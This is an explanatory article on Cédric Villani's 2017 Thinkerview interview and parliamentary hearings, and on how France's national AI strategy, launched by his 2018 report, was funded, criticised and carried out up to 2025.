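# Cédric Villani's Thinkerview interview and France's AI strategy

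## The interview of December 2017 and its setting

Cédric Villani is a French mathematician who sat in the National Assembly from 2017 to 2022. In his first months as a deputy, he led a government mission on artificial intelligence (AI). Its March 2018 report launched France's national AI strategy, a programme of public spending and other measures that the state has since renewed. On Tuesday 5 December 2017, about halfway through the mission, he gave a live interview to Thinkerview, a French YouTube channel that specialises in long conversations. The broadcast was titled "Intelligence artificielle perspectives futures" (roughly, "Artificial intelligence: future prospects"). It began at 19:15 and lasted 79 minutes, according to its entry in TheTVDB, an online catalogue of television and web series (*Cédric Villani : Intelligence artificielle perspectives futures*, 2020).

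The interview took place sixteen weeks before Villani's report, "Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle" ("For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence"), so it cannot be a commentary on the report. The report appeared on 28 March 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron gave a speech on AI at the Collège de France the next day (Besse, Garivier and colleagues, 2018, *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*). There seems to be no published transcript, and the nearest full record of Villani's thinking is a parliamentary hearing two days after the interview. He does not appear to have returned to the channel after the report came out.

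### Thinkerview

On its website, Thinkerview lists three aims: to test ideas by finding their flaws and limits, to hear points of view that get little media coverage, and to grasp the complexity of present and future issues. In a description on the site, Marc Ullmann calls the channel an independent group born of the internet and contrasts it with think tanks beholden to political parties or private interests. Volunteers run the channel and ask for donations through the crowdfunding site Tipeee. Independence is the channel's own claim, but it broadly fits what is known of its funding. In *Searching for Sky*, a critical profile from 2023, Vescera found one other source of money in public records, a single €50,000 grant from France's national cultural service.

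The interviewer is an anonymous former hacker who goes by "Sky" and stays off camera while the guest sits in a plain grey chair. Interviews average about two hours, so Villani's was relatively short. Opinions differ on how hard Sky presses his guests. Vescera complains that he rarely cuts anyone off, and that in 2016 he didn't ask the Belgian essayist Michel Collon for proof when Collon accused the CIA of training Islamic State recruits. In an April 2019 review on Apple Podcasts, a listener complained instead that Sky interrupts and that his questions reveal his own opinions. Neither comment is about the Villani interview.

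Villani also appeared before the channel became famous. It grew from 200,000 to 310,000 subscribers during the Yellow Vest protests a year later, and had more than 1.1 million by 2023. The tool that lets users flag doubtful claims on the channel's website dates from 2018, so it was not available during the live broadcast.

### Villani and his mission

Villani won the Fields Medal in mathematics in 2010. He directed the Institut Henri-Poincaré, a mathematics institute in Paris, from 2009 to 2017, according to the biography in CDScope's *L’IA aidera les humains à réparer la planète*. He then won a parliamentary seat in the Essonne, south of Paris. He was also first vice-president of OPECST, the office where deputies and senators jointly assess scientific and technological choices. AI for Humanity, the website of his report, lists both parliamentary roles alongside his academic ones.

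Villani's small team included Marc Schoenauer, a research director at the national computer science institute Inria, and staff of the Conseil national du numérique, the government's advisory council on digital matters. At the hearing of 7 December, Villani summarised for his OPECST colleagues the two goals in the Prime Minister's mission letter. The team was to propose a strategy that would make France and Europe as competitive as possible in AI, and to ensure that the whole of society benefited, so that AI did not widen inequalities. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017), the official record of that hearing, is the source for what follows.

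Before the mission began, the previous government had commissioned a quick survey called France IA, and OPECST had published a report by Dominique Gillot and Claude de Ganay. Villani thought that French politicians had recognised the importance of AI late, though earlier than many of their European neighbours. He wanted to go further than both documents by proposing actions. For him, the main question was how to get from the present situation to the desired one. By early December, some 600 people were in contact with the mission, and it had heard from about 250 of them, mostly at round tables. It had also just opened a website for public contributions, and Villani said that if one in ten proved interesting, that could already count for a lot.

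The mission received requests for talks and interviews every day, and Thinkerview was one of several outlets Villani spoke to. A month earlier, he had given an interview to the review that published *L'entreprise à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017), an issue on AI and business from INHESJ, a state institute for security studies.

### Machine learning as it stood in 2017

Most of the excitement that had led to the mission was about machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data, whereas older programs needed a person to write out every rule. For example, software can learn to spot tumours from thousands of scans that doctors have already labelled. It assigns a label to each scan, compares it with the doctor's, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, it can label new scans. In a neural network, those numbers are the strengths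 of the connections between simple calculating units arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many layers.

Neural networks were an old idea that the best experts had taken for a dead end, Villani told the hearing. Then in 2012 a team using them won an international AI competition, and five years later they were everywhere. They had even changed the demand for hardware, because they run on different processors from those of classical scientific computing. He admitted that he had not seen it coming. About ten years earlier he had warned a close collaborator against moving into a field where little was happening, and he now called that a complete mistake. (He has since extended the point to his profession: Dufeigneux (2026), in *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd’hui Cedric Villani*, reports him conceding that scientists had been naive about AI.)

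He declined to define AI precisely. It was a loose set of techniques that let software give answers so fine that one would naively have thought they required human intelligence. Regards' *L’IA rend fou*, an interview from July 2026, has him recalling much the same "pseudo-definition" from his mission days. For practical purposes he sorted the methods into three families:

- expert systems, in which people write down causes, consequences and decision rules that they already know;
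- statistical learning, in which software trains on a very large number of examples and handles new cases by analogy;
- exploration, in which software tries out situations that nobody foresaw and keeps what works.

AlphaGo, the program that had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game go, combined two of these approaches. It first learned from many expert games which moves a strong human would play, then explored on its own, sometimes finding moves no human had thought of. A later version learned by exploration alone, without human games, and beat the first decisively. Exploration works for go because a computer can easily judge whether a position is strong. It does not work for medical diagnosis because software cannot test internally whether a patient would live, so medicine relied mainly on statistics.

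The distinction had legal consequences, which made the lecture on methods relevant to a policy hearing. If statistical learning produced a system, checking the code for bugs is no longer enough. Responsibility for the system's errors extends to the training data: who collected them, who checked them for bias, and whether someone slipped in malicious examples.

Villani was frank about how little theory there was to explain why AI worked. He liked to quote the head of a leading European AI laboratory, who compared the specialist to an alchemist with a book of spells that work for reasons he cannot explain. He also repeated a rule of thumb of the time, that an algorithm can replace any decision a human makes in under a second. He considered AI excellent at games and at well-bounded tasks with a measurable score, poor at common sense, and very poor at really understanding a text. That last judgement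 was fair in 2017, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, have since made it outdated.

### The diagnosis and the six lines of work

Villani considered France and Europe strong in AI research but weak in nearly everything around it. Scientific expertise was fairly well spread across the world, but American and now Chinese giants dominated the AI economy. Canada had risen to prominence with several hundred million dollars a year of public and private money, and Israel had also become prominent. Europe lagged in computing infrastructure, in turning research into business and in explaining AI to its citizens. He put the gap with North America in infrastructure investment at several tens of billions of euros, a figure that came from the mission's hearings, but gave no breakdown.

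He also worried that Europeans tended to be anxious about AI, and he had heard of small firms turning it down for fear of losing control of their craft or falling under foreign domination. He partly blamed a few film clichés: the computer of *2001*, the enslaving machines of *The Matrix* and the love story of *Her*. In his presentation, he mentioned machines taking over the world only as a myth that weighed on the debate.

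The provisional programme had six parts. On industrial policy, Villani wanted to start with health, transport, defence and the environment, where the technology was mature and demand was strong. Education and the inclusion of disabled or dependent people would come later and more experimentally, with "sandboxes" in which the state loosens its controls to see what happens. He expected each sector to need slow groundwork of its own. The Paris public hospitals, for example, had spent years building a data platform, much of that time negotiating closely with the data protection authority (CNIL), and then had to decide internally who could open which files.

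The mission would clearly support the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that was to apply from May 2018. Villani argued that protecting data builds trust, which helps the technology in the long run. He was equally firm that Europe should not add further rules beyond the GDPR.

Another line covered employment and training, the subject he claimed to know least about. He said nobody could honestly say whether AI would bring mass unemployment or a recovery, so he proposed to monitor, experiment and train. He thought the most useful people would have two skills, such as doctors who could also analyse large data sets. An environmental line dealt with the energy that computing consumes, with proposals for energy-efficient chip designs, the reuse of waste heat and labels for consumers. It also included a case for technological sovereignty, a country's ability to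 use essential technology without depending on foreign firms or governments, because Europe could not be content to have other continents build its components. A line on ethics, trust and responsibility covered methods for explaining what an algorithm does and public debate on sensitive uses, including defence.

The last line, on research, contained what he called his hardest finding. French researchers were leaving universities for the laboratories of Google and Facebook, and money was only part of the reason. They told the mission that they had more freedom there, because they could launch a huge computation or buy equipment without asking permission and no longer lost weeks to grant applications. This testimony is the most concrete part of the diagnosis, and it suggests a remedy, less paperwork, that would cost far less than tens of billions of euros.

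### Questions from members and experts

The session was friendly. Villani was presenting to an office where he held a senior post, and Gillot, co-author of the earlier report, approved of everything. She asked for more attention to disability, arguing that extreme users drive progress for all, and Villani gave the example of the remote control, which was first meant for paralysed people. She also suggested moving closer to American firms as a counterweight to Chinese and Indian ones. He left that open, saying Europe could join a grand alliance or act independently.

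Senator Michel Amiel, a doctor by training, asked about areas short of physicians, the bioethics law due for revision in 2018, and unfair competition from countries with fewer ethical scruples. Villani thought AI could help handle routine cases and identify patients who needed to travel to a specialist. He confirmed that the bioethics review would cover AI. He leaned towards a new independent body for AI ethics more widely, since CNIL and the digital council would face conflicts of interest. He did not really answer the question about unfair competition, saying only that France should not rule out working with China, provided it knew what it wanted.

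Senator Stéphane Piednoir, a mathematics teacher, doubted that French schools still produced good scientists. Villani agreed in harsher terms. He called the science stream of the baccalauréat a general diploma with a scientific label, and said that France had come last in the OECD on fractions in the latest international test.

Gérard Roucairol, honorary president of the Académie des technologies, made the only substantive correction. He said that Europe, and France in particular, had already caught up in large-scale computing, and that AI needed specialised processors inside machines that Europeans knew how to build. This seems to conflict with Villani's account of a gap in computing infrastructure, but Villani did not address the point. Both claims can be true if Roucairol meant scientific supercomputers and Villani meant the capacity to train neural networks, which Villani himself had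 said use different chips. They agreed on the political conclusion. Roucairol recalled past embargoes, and Villani replied that Europe had to master the whole chain or remain dependent.

Max Dauchet, who chaired a national commission on research ethics in computing, raised the case of APB, the much-criticised system that had matched school leavers to university places. He asked whether the state was bending people's choices to suit an elegant algorithm. Villani answered that what is feasible and what people want have to be adjusted to each other. He said APB's worst failure was how humans had governed it, a point he had also made in a newspaper article on 5 December, the day of the Thinkerview broadcast. He added that a person must always be able to answer for a decision and explain how an algorithm contributed to it. He closed by saying that AI should not make slaves of us, meaning that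 people should not let technology dictate their decisions.

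## Villani's case for a public AI strategy

The six lines of work that Villani outlined in December 2017 became the six parts of his report. He presented it to parliament on 5 April 2018, a week after publication, at a joint session of OPECST and the National Assembly's economic affairs committee. The public could send in questions online. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), he explained that "donner un sens" can mean to set a direction, make sense of something or explain it. He wanted public policy to do all three for AI, which had developed largely outside its reach.

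### The diagnosis

AI depends on data and skilled people, and a few foreign companies were attracting both. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2018), the English edition of the report, cited a study in which American platforms received almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in France over one month. Russia and China kept most of their own users' data. A platform with a lot of data attracts outside developers and customers, who bring it more data, so its lead tends to grow. The team expected the leading countries to take much of the value of the industries that AI transformed and to control systems that everyone else relied on. They wrote that in many respects France and Europe were already "cybercolonies", a word from a 2013 report by Catherine Morin-Desailly.

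They concluded that market forces alone could not guarantee political independence. This core argument is better than a general plea for subsidies because it rests on things that private firms have little reason to do. For example, a carmaker gains nothing by handing its data to a rival, even if both would gain from a common pool, so someone has to organise the exchange.

Villani had said in December that French research was strong but was losing people to private laboratories, and the report added figures. A new researcher with eight years of higher education earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Only about 12% of applications to the national research agency's 2016 and 2017 calls succeeded, and fewer than 5% did in one European programme. Master's courses were turning away bright students for lack of room. The team did not give a number for the departures, but they are worrying because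 researchers also teach, so each one who leaves reduces the supply of future researchers and engineers.

Good research also produced too few companies. A French firm with years of valuable data typically went to an American giant, which offered advice, design and development in exchange for the data. Smaller French suppliers could often do the job just as well, sometimes for less, but customers didn't know about them. When the French company Therapixel won an international competition in medical imaging, the French press hardly noticed. The team proposed an information desk for buyers, a label for French AI firms and awards for products that had already worked for a customer.

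### Opening and pooling data

Villani told parliament that an expert had shown the mission a study of medical treatments whose results depended much more on the quality of the database than on the choice of algorithm. One study is weak support for an industrial policy, and Villani and colleagues noted that small data sets can give good results with the right model. Still, they made data the first and longest part of the report. They thought the big platforms had already won the contest for personal data, but that the contest for specialised data, from hospitals, roads or power networks, was still open.

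In a 2017 study financed by the European Union, around 90% of the businesses questioned did not share data with other businesses. This was a problem for driverless cars, for example, because no manufacturer could foresee everything by itself. Each was collecting its own driving situations and needed a year's worth to cover the weather, and situations recorded in Paris are of limited use in Mumbai. If manufacturers pooled at least some of this data, each car could be tested on situations from all of them, and a court could judge it against a common standard after an accident.

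The state would first encourage data sharing through meetings between data holders and start-ups, model contracts, and an offer to act as a trusted third party. It would also open more of its own data, and could compel private firms to open theirs only case by case, where the public interest justified it. The team rejected a general duty to open data because it might discourage firms from collecting data and might benefit the internet giants most.

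That last risk applies to the whole data policy, since Google can use open data as easily as a start-up in Lyon. Asked online how France could share data and keep its sovereignty, Villani answered that there are degrees of access, and that European or public bodies might see more than others. But he did not want to shut foreigners out on principle, and said it would be criminal to stop a foreign company from developing an application of vital importance.

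Two proposals relied on the law. Researchers who had paid to read a database still needed its owner's permission to copy it for automated analysis. France had already passed an exception for public research, and the team wanted it to issue the decree that would bring the exception into force. The team also proposed using the new European right to retrieve one's personal data from a service. For example, a mayor could ask residents to donate their travel records to improve local traffic.

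### Four sectors and the state as customer

The team kept Villani's four priority sectors from December (health, transport, the environment and defence) and wanted to concentrate public money on them. Each mattered to the public, already had firms and data, and needed state support. Banking and insurance were also French strengths, but private investment there was well under way and the firms did not want the state involved. Defence had its own chapter in the team's report. In *Villani's Report* (2018), IRIS, a French think tank on international affairs, took the importance given to defence as a sign that French strategy was changing.

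Each sector would have a shared platform of data, software and computing power, with different access rights for researchers, companies and public bodies. It would also have "sandboxes", which Villani had suggested in December. In the report's version, an innovator would submit a single file and could get temporary relief from certain rules, help with the rest and a real place to run trials. If the regulator did not answer within three months, the application would be approved automatically.

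The team admired how DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds research. DARPA gives expert managers three to five years, pays several teams to work on the same problem and tolerates success rates as low as 10%. The team admitted that France could not simply copy this model, because it had neither the money nor the same close ties between the army and industry.

The state could also help by buying new products. Villani and colleagues put public procurement at about €70 billion a year and mentioned estimates as high as €200 billion, but little of it went to new products. Officials who sign a contract can be personally liable if the purchase fails, so they choose what others have bought before. The team proposed to protect them from this liability except in cases of foul play or deliberate abuse. Under ordinary rules, a start-up whose trial succeeded also had to compete again for the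 purchase order, which often never came. The team therefore favoured contracts that cover both the trial and the final purchase.

They wanted to align the French threshold for formal tendering, €25,000, with the European ones, which started at €144,000. (The English text says "lower" the French threshold, but aligning it would raise it.) Inside government, a coordinator would oversee the strategy, and a centre of about thirty specialists would advise ministries that lacked the skills.

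### From a departing researcher to a research institute

The team proposed a network of four to six Interdisciplinary Institutes for Artificial Intelligence, or 3IA institutes, which it called its flagship measure. The network addressed a complaint Villani had reported in December, that paperwork and grant applications left public researchers with less freedom than they would have in private laboratories.

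A researcher who joined an institute full time would get a better salary and a budget for doctoral students and postdocs, without applying for each project. In return, they would teach one or two modules a year and lead a seminar. They could buy equipment with a purchasing card, and the administration would check the purchases afterwards. Companies would pay to take part, on a scale that small firms could afford, and standard agreements would settle intellectual property in about a week. An independent international jury would choose the institutes, which would have at least seven years of renewable funding.

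The team expected French researchers to stay or come home, more students to learn from leading researchers, and ideas to become prototypes and companies sooner. The reasoning is sound on bureaucracy, because the state created the problem and can remove it, but weaker on careers. The team said that permanent posts were one of the last advantages French research had over its competitors, yet institute posts would be secondments or direct hires, and only some holders might obtain permanent positions after at least five years. Someone leaving Google for Paris would therefore give up a high salary without necessarily gaining job security.

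Pay was the other difficulty. The team called for at least doubling starting salaries across public research, but conceded that even this would not match what the technology giants paid. They also wanted to let public researchers spend up to half their time in industry, at private-sector rates. This might keep researchers who would otherwise leave, or it might make leaving easier.

Researchers also needed computing power. Training a neural network takes graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. The team proposed a national supercomputer for AI, free for researchers and their industrial partners on joint projects. Only a small part of research needs thousands of GPUs, so for the majority of projects, which need a few dozen, the team also proposed a package of time on a European commercial cloud.

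### Work and training

Villani told parliament that employment was still the vaguest part, which reflected how widely the forecasts differed. Frey and Osborne, at Oxford, had put 47% of American jobs at risk over two decades, and the consultancy Roland Berger had put 42% of French jobs at risk over a similar period. France's Employment Advisory Council expected only 10% to disappear, but thought that half of all jobs could have more than 50% of their content automated. Villani and his colleagues leaned towards the council's view that more jobs would change than disappear. Cleaners came first on the council's list of the most exposed occupations, with about 320,000 jobs, or 21% of the total. Nearly every other occupation listed was manual or in basic services. The team also warned that office workers were exposed, which now looks like the more important point.

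They proposed a permanent public body to anticipate these changes and test responses. They complained that studies of the future of work led to lively debates, after which policy barely changed. The new body would publish yearly forecasts and run trials, such as contacting people in threatened occupations and offering retraining before they asked for it. Part of a €15 billion skills plan for 2018–2022 could pay for this.

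Another proposal dealt with who should pay for retraining. French companies contributed according to their payroll, so a start-up with 50 employees could sell self-driving software to a carmaker with tens of thousands, take a large share of the profit and contribute almost nothing to retraining the carmaker's staff. The team estimated that software made up 40% of a car's added value and thought it could reach 70% within ten years. They rejected a tax on robots or algorithms, which would be hard to define and could fall on the company that used the software rather than the one that profited from it. Instead, they wanted the International Labour Organization or similar bodies to try out negotiations along the whole production chain, though the start-up would seem to have little reason to take part.

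The team also worried about the quality of the work that remained. In some warehouses, employees already did little more than follow a machine's orders. The team wanted labour law and company bargaining to address such cases. It also aimed to triple the number of AI graduates within three years, including people with two or three years of higher education and people with joint degrees such as law and AI.

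### Energy and inclusion

The part on ecology opens with a projection from the American semiconductor industry that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produced. The projection extends a trend to an impossible point, and it comes from an industry report subtitled "a call to action", so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast. The worry about energy use was still reasonable. The team noted that efficiency alone might not help, because people often spend what they save on more consumption, which economists call the rebound effect.

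Villani's team proposed a public website for comparing the environmental cost of digital products, a label for efficient cloud providers and support for reusing heat from data centres. A bank's data centre near Paris already supplied heat to a local water sports centre. The team was especially hopeful about neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by keeping memory and calculation close together. IBM's TrueNorth used 20 milliwatts per square centimetre, against 100 watts for conventional computers, a five-thousandfold difference. But TrueNorth only ran networks that had been trained elsewhere, and training is the energy-intensive part. The team also wanted the state to open its data on weather, farming, energy and biodiversity, ideally before 2019.

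The report called for a standing ethics committee and ways to audit algorithms, then ended with a part on inclusion. Women held 33% of digital jobs in France, but only 12% when support and general roles were excluded. Villani and his colleagues presented this as a problem of both fairness and quality, since a narrow group of designers may not notice the biases in its data. They set a target of 40% women among students on digital courses, and proposed a grant or an accreditation for institutions that reached it quickly. The deadline is unclear because the summary gives 2020 and the chapter itself gives 2025.

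Two foreign examples suggest that the share of women in computer science can rise quickly. At Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, it rose from 7% in 1995 to 39% in 2000, and at a Norwegian university it went from 6% to 38% in a year. However, a single university can raise its share by drawing women who would have studied the subject elsewhere, which a whole country can't do.

### Why the strategy had to be European

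Villani was convinced that France could not keep its place in AI without Europe. France was too small as a market, a pool of skills and a political force, whereas Europe had almost 500 million consumers. He also believed that Europe would not act without France. Britain had been the first large western European country with a strategy, but Brexit had made its position unclear, so he thought France would have to lead the project.

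France also could not legally act alone to favour European suppliers in public contracts, or to renegotiate the agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. The team thought this agreement gave too little protection. France could not rebuild the industrial base alone either. European firms had largely given up making advanced processors, and the experts the team consulted could name only one European cloud company, OVH, that seemed able to compete internationally. The team suggested that Europe design new, energy-efficient chips instead of trying to catch up with existing chipmakers.

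They wanted to begin the European strategy with Germany and bring in Italy for robotics. Transport was the natural first project because of the French and German car industries. The other three priority sectors, health, defence and the environment, were less suited to immediate European action, partly because national laws differed, so France would have to start on those alone.

### Questions in parliament

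The mood on 5 April was as friendly as in December, and the sharpest objection came from a member of the public, who asked online whether it was contradictory to want France to lead while helping American and Asian giants to set up there. DeepMind, Fujitsu and Samsung had announced plans for France on the day the report came out. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Villani saw no contradiction. He argued that foreign investment proved France had talent worth coming for, and that protectionism would waste the momentum. But he had just told the same audience that, without reform, these laboratories would suck up French researchers. His position therefore depends on public research improving fast enough to compete with them for talent.

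Another online question was whether AI's need for data clashed with the GDPR. Villani acknowledged a tension but repeated his December argument that data protection builds trust. Without it, he said, people would share far less medical data. He compared the law to a safety net that allows acrobatics.

Senator Florence Lassarade, a doctor, asked whether chatbots that diagnose and prescribe without a physician would endanger patients or make doctors intellectually lazy. Villani replied that in well-studied cancer tests, algorithms were about as reliable as humans, and the two together were close to 100% reliable. He favoured cooperation over replacement, but did not address the question about laziness.

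Deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel asked the most searching questions. She found the report thin on software compared with data, and asked for a timetable, a cost and a way to reach 40% women in two years. Villani answered that algorithms circulate freely among researchers worldwide, so the fiercest competition was over data and the ability to experiment. On cost, he said the team had made many calculations but deliberately left them out, because adding up research, infrastructure and training would be like adding cabbages to carrots. He pointed to the €1.5 billion the government had just promised and said research came first. The differences between these budgets are a good reason not to give one total, but they don't explain why the report has no figure for each measure. On women, he admitted that the target was ambitious and said he was counting on mentoring and targeted publicity. The share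 of women entering the École normale supérieure, his old school, was if anything lower than 25 years earlier.

Deputy Huguette Tiegna feared that running the computers would use up the energy AI saved. Villani recommended large dedicated centres, where operators can control consumption and recover heat. He also recommended research on more energy-efficient chips. Gérard Longuet, the senator who chaired OPECST, later said that a fully centralised system was not necessarily best in densely populated regions.

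Deputy Jean-Luc Fugit said that the effects on employment were still unclear and asked how schools and lifelong training should adapt. Villani talked about better teacher training, a new computer science option for the baccalauréat and a general science course for all lycée pupils, but said little about adults already in work. When asked online about AI in teaching, he was cautious. He said that some American states had rated teachers with an algorithm whose unstable results led schools to dismiss good teachers.

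Claude de Ganay, who co-wrote OPECST's earlier report on AI, asked for a parliamentary mission to check whether the government kept its promises, especially on funding. Villani agreed that OPECST should return to the subject, and noted that evaluating research policy was already part of its job.

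## Could the strategy make France a force in AI?

Villani thought that public research, shared data and a few well-chosen sectors could give France and Europe a place in AI. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) reports that he summed up the programme in three words at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018, "experimentation, sharing, sovereignty". One critic found too little industry in the report, and another found too much.

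### The critics

Olivier Ezratty, a French technology consultant, published *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani* on his blog, Opinions Libres, on 30 March 2018. He praised the report's introduction, its attention to ethics and its effort to attract girls to computing, but he saw no plan for industrial leadership. This puzzled him because the mission's interim report of December 2017 had put an ambitious industrial policy first. By his count, 113 of the 135 proposals concerned the use and sale of AI inside France. He argued that it is almost impossible to build a world leader in digital technology without a large, uniform market like the American or Chinese one. He considered France too small and Europe too fragmented, so he thought a serious plan had to explain how start-ups would sell abroad, above all in the United States.

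He also doubted that data would help much. Data about French patients or roads mostly serve French uses, and the more open they are, the less advantage they give anyone. Health and transport had a similar drawback, because a supplier has to adapt its system to each country, while a generic product can sell everywhere. He thought the planned research institutes rested on an old French belief that research turns into innovation by itself. Ideas in AI are mostly public, so others can make money from them.

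Villani's team had already answered part of this by calling for a European strategy, but Ezratty found the European part thin. The proposal for a Franco-German robotics industry, for example, referred only to a research project with a single French laboratory. He also noticed that the report did not discuss research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. DeepMind was already working on it, and the omission looks larger now.

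Antoine Petit, head of the national research centre CNRS, had voiced a related worry at the Collège de France, warning the French not to become specialists in ethics while the Americans and Chinese became specialists in business. Ezratty reports that the warning drew loud applause.

In *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination*, the artist Grégory Chatonsky objected to the future that the report took for granted. He thought Villani was naive to seek less inequality while treating companies as reliable partners of the state and ignoring who held power and capital. He also criticized the report's "solutionism", in which the state makes AI green because it uses a lot of energy, and green AI is then supposed to solve the ecological crisis in general. For him, the worst flaw was a narrow idea of usefulness. The report promised to give AI a meaning but left out art and culture, although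 people adopt what they desire and not only what is useful.

The second complaint is overstated, since Villani's team had warned that efficiency gains can lead to more consumption. The third is harder to dismiss. Culture later entered the strategy through a European alliance for language technologies based in Villers-Cotterêts, north-east of Paris, but largely as a source of training data, which is close to what Chatonsky feared.

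### What became of the €1.5 billion

Macron closed the day at the Collège de France by promising more than €1.5 billion for AI over his five-year term. According to Cassard, nearly €400 million of it was for calls for projects and innovation challenges. Macron also announced a network of four or five institutes coordinated by Inria, individual chairs to attract leading researchers, and twice as many AI training places in higher education. Ezratty called the sum ridiculous next to the $15 billion announced by the Chinese company Alibaba, but respectable by the standards of European governments. He added that Alibaba's figure included a large reserve for buying other companies.

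The best account of what followed is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. The Cour had already evaluated the research part of the strategy in April 2023. For the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, it had to use approximate figures because the ministries had not kept rigorous accounts.

| First phase, 2018–2022 | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
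|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Business | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The state therefore committed about five-sixths of what it had planned. Research received more than planned, business received less than a third of its planned share, and the training programme never happened. If Ezratty was right that the plan was weak on industry, his criticism applies even more to what the state actually funded.

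Results in the four sectors Villani had chosen were also weak. About a dozen "AI Challenges" brought together start-ups and organisations with a problem to solve. The sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously tested whether the solutions were robust.

The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy. The government announced it in November 2021 with €1.5 billion of state money, then cut that to €1.06 billion. Roughly two-thirds went to research and higher education, and only €10 million, or 1%, to helping companies adopt AI. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. Some of the caution was reasonable, since public bodies wanted to assess projects properly, but the state took three years after announcing the largest scheme to commit any money to it.

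Private partners contributed far more to the new research centres than the required 20%, and several rankings put France first in Europe for generative AI. But schools, adult training and public services fell behind, and the government cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital education after more than two years of preparation. About a third of the Villani mission's recommendations remained largely unimplemented in 2025.

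The government gives a more flattering account. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a February dossier from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, says the strategy has made France an AI "champion", with more than €2.5 billion invested since 2018. The Cour's two totals, from several months later, add up to about €2.1 billion committed. The difference may come from what each side counts, since a wider tally of AI projects across France 2030, the state's general investment plan, reaches €3.4 billion. Either way, the government launched both later phases without a full evaluation of what came before.

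### The institutes

In April 2019, an international jury chose four 3IA institutes, in Paris, Grenoble and Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur. Inria estimates that in four years the institutes brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained over 13,000 people a year. Inria coordinated the research programme and initially ran the Paris institute, so it was partly assessing its own work. Still, the Cour agrees that the focus on research kept France from falling behind and gave AI a clearer place in the universities.

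The institutes were less successful at countering the brain drain. Only 8% of their 150 chairs were international, and efforts to recruit researchers from abroad fell short, partly because of pay. The institutes did not really get going until 2021. Villani's team had asked for at least seven years of renewable funding, but they got four. In 2023 the deputy Philippe Pradal asked the government about the future of the institute in his region (Pradal, in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*).

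Their successors are nine "AI Clusters", which include the four original institutes. The state first planned to give them €450 million over seven years, then reduced this to €360 million over five. The money mostly pays for temporary jobs, so the clusters have not solved the problem of permanent posts. They aim to raise the number of people they train each year from about 39,000 in 2023 to more than 100,000 in 2030.

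### Models, computing power and Mistral AI

France came close to an early success in large language models. Bloom, the model from the BigScience research project, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, but nobody assembled the companies and money needed to turn it into something like ChatGPT. This is the best evidence for Ezratty's claim that research does not become a product by itself. The national research programme designed from late 2021 did not make generative AI a priority, despite wide consultation of scientists.

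France had one company working on such models at the start of 2023 and about ten within months. The best known is Mistral AI, which Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded in Paris that year. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, more than the state budgeted for the strategy's whole second phase. Most of the money came from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral gives France a serious developer of general-purpose models, which few countries have, but it remains behind the leading American laboratories.

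The timing suggests that public subsidies came too late to explain this. The main call for generative AI projects first committed money in June 2024 and had paid out only €9 million a year later. Other public support came earlier. The national AI coordinator met many founders before they had created their companies or decided to stay in France, and the public investment bank Bpifrance joined Mistral's first funding round. The state had also paid for much of the education and research behind this generation of engineers.

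The foreign laboratories also trained people who left to start a French company. Mensch had worked for DeepMind in Paris, and Lample and Lacroix for Meta. Ezratty had compared such laboratories to wolves let into the sheepfold of French science, and Villani feared they would drain public research. The company's founding supports Villani's decision to welcome them, but one company isn't enough to show that he was right.

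Computing power is a more direct result of the strategy. The public supercomputer Jean Zay opened in 2019 with 16 petaflop/s (16 million billion calculations per second), against 200 for Summit in the United States. Extensions later brought it to 126. Ezratty had predicted that such a machine would be out of date on its first day, and it was certainly behind the leaders. But researchers could use it free for open work, and requests for the enlarged machine exceed five times its capacity. A much larger one, Alice Recoque, was due by the end of 2026. Chips are still a weak point, as Ezratty had warned, because French designers struggle to stand out and raise money.

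France has also made progress on broader measures. The Cour counts more than 1,000 French AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. France has over 4,000 AI researchers, the third-highest number in the world. It rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. Institutes founded in 2019 probably contributed little to such a rapid rise, so the ranking is weak evidence that the strategy worked.

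The Cour concludes that France leads Europe and is comparable to any competitor except the United States and China. That is an achievement, but Villani wanted Europe to stand up to those two countries. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale after a European summit on digital sovereignty in November 2025, a deputy said that the American federal government spends several billion dollars a year on civilian AI research, and that China mobilises tens of billions through the state and related bodies. France had committed roughly €250–280 million a year to its strategy.

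### The Paris summit and the third phase

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France and India co-chaired an AI summit in Paris with representatives of more than 100 countries. About sixty countries adopted the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. France gained diplomatic visibility, and the summit launched many initiatives, including a foundation for AI in the public interest.

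The summit is best known in France for the €109 billion in private investment announced for the coming years, mainly for data centres. One large project, a 1.4-gigawatt campus, involves Bpifrance, an Emirati investment fund, the AI company Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia. Such sites bring computing power to France, but their effect on sovereignty depends on who owns them, who may use them and whose chips they contain. In a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, Valentin has since contrasted the announcements with the Cour's findings.

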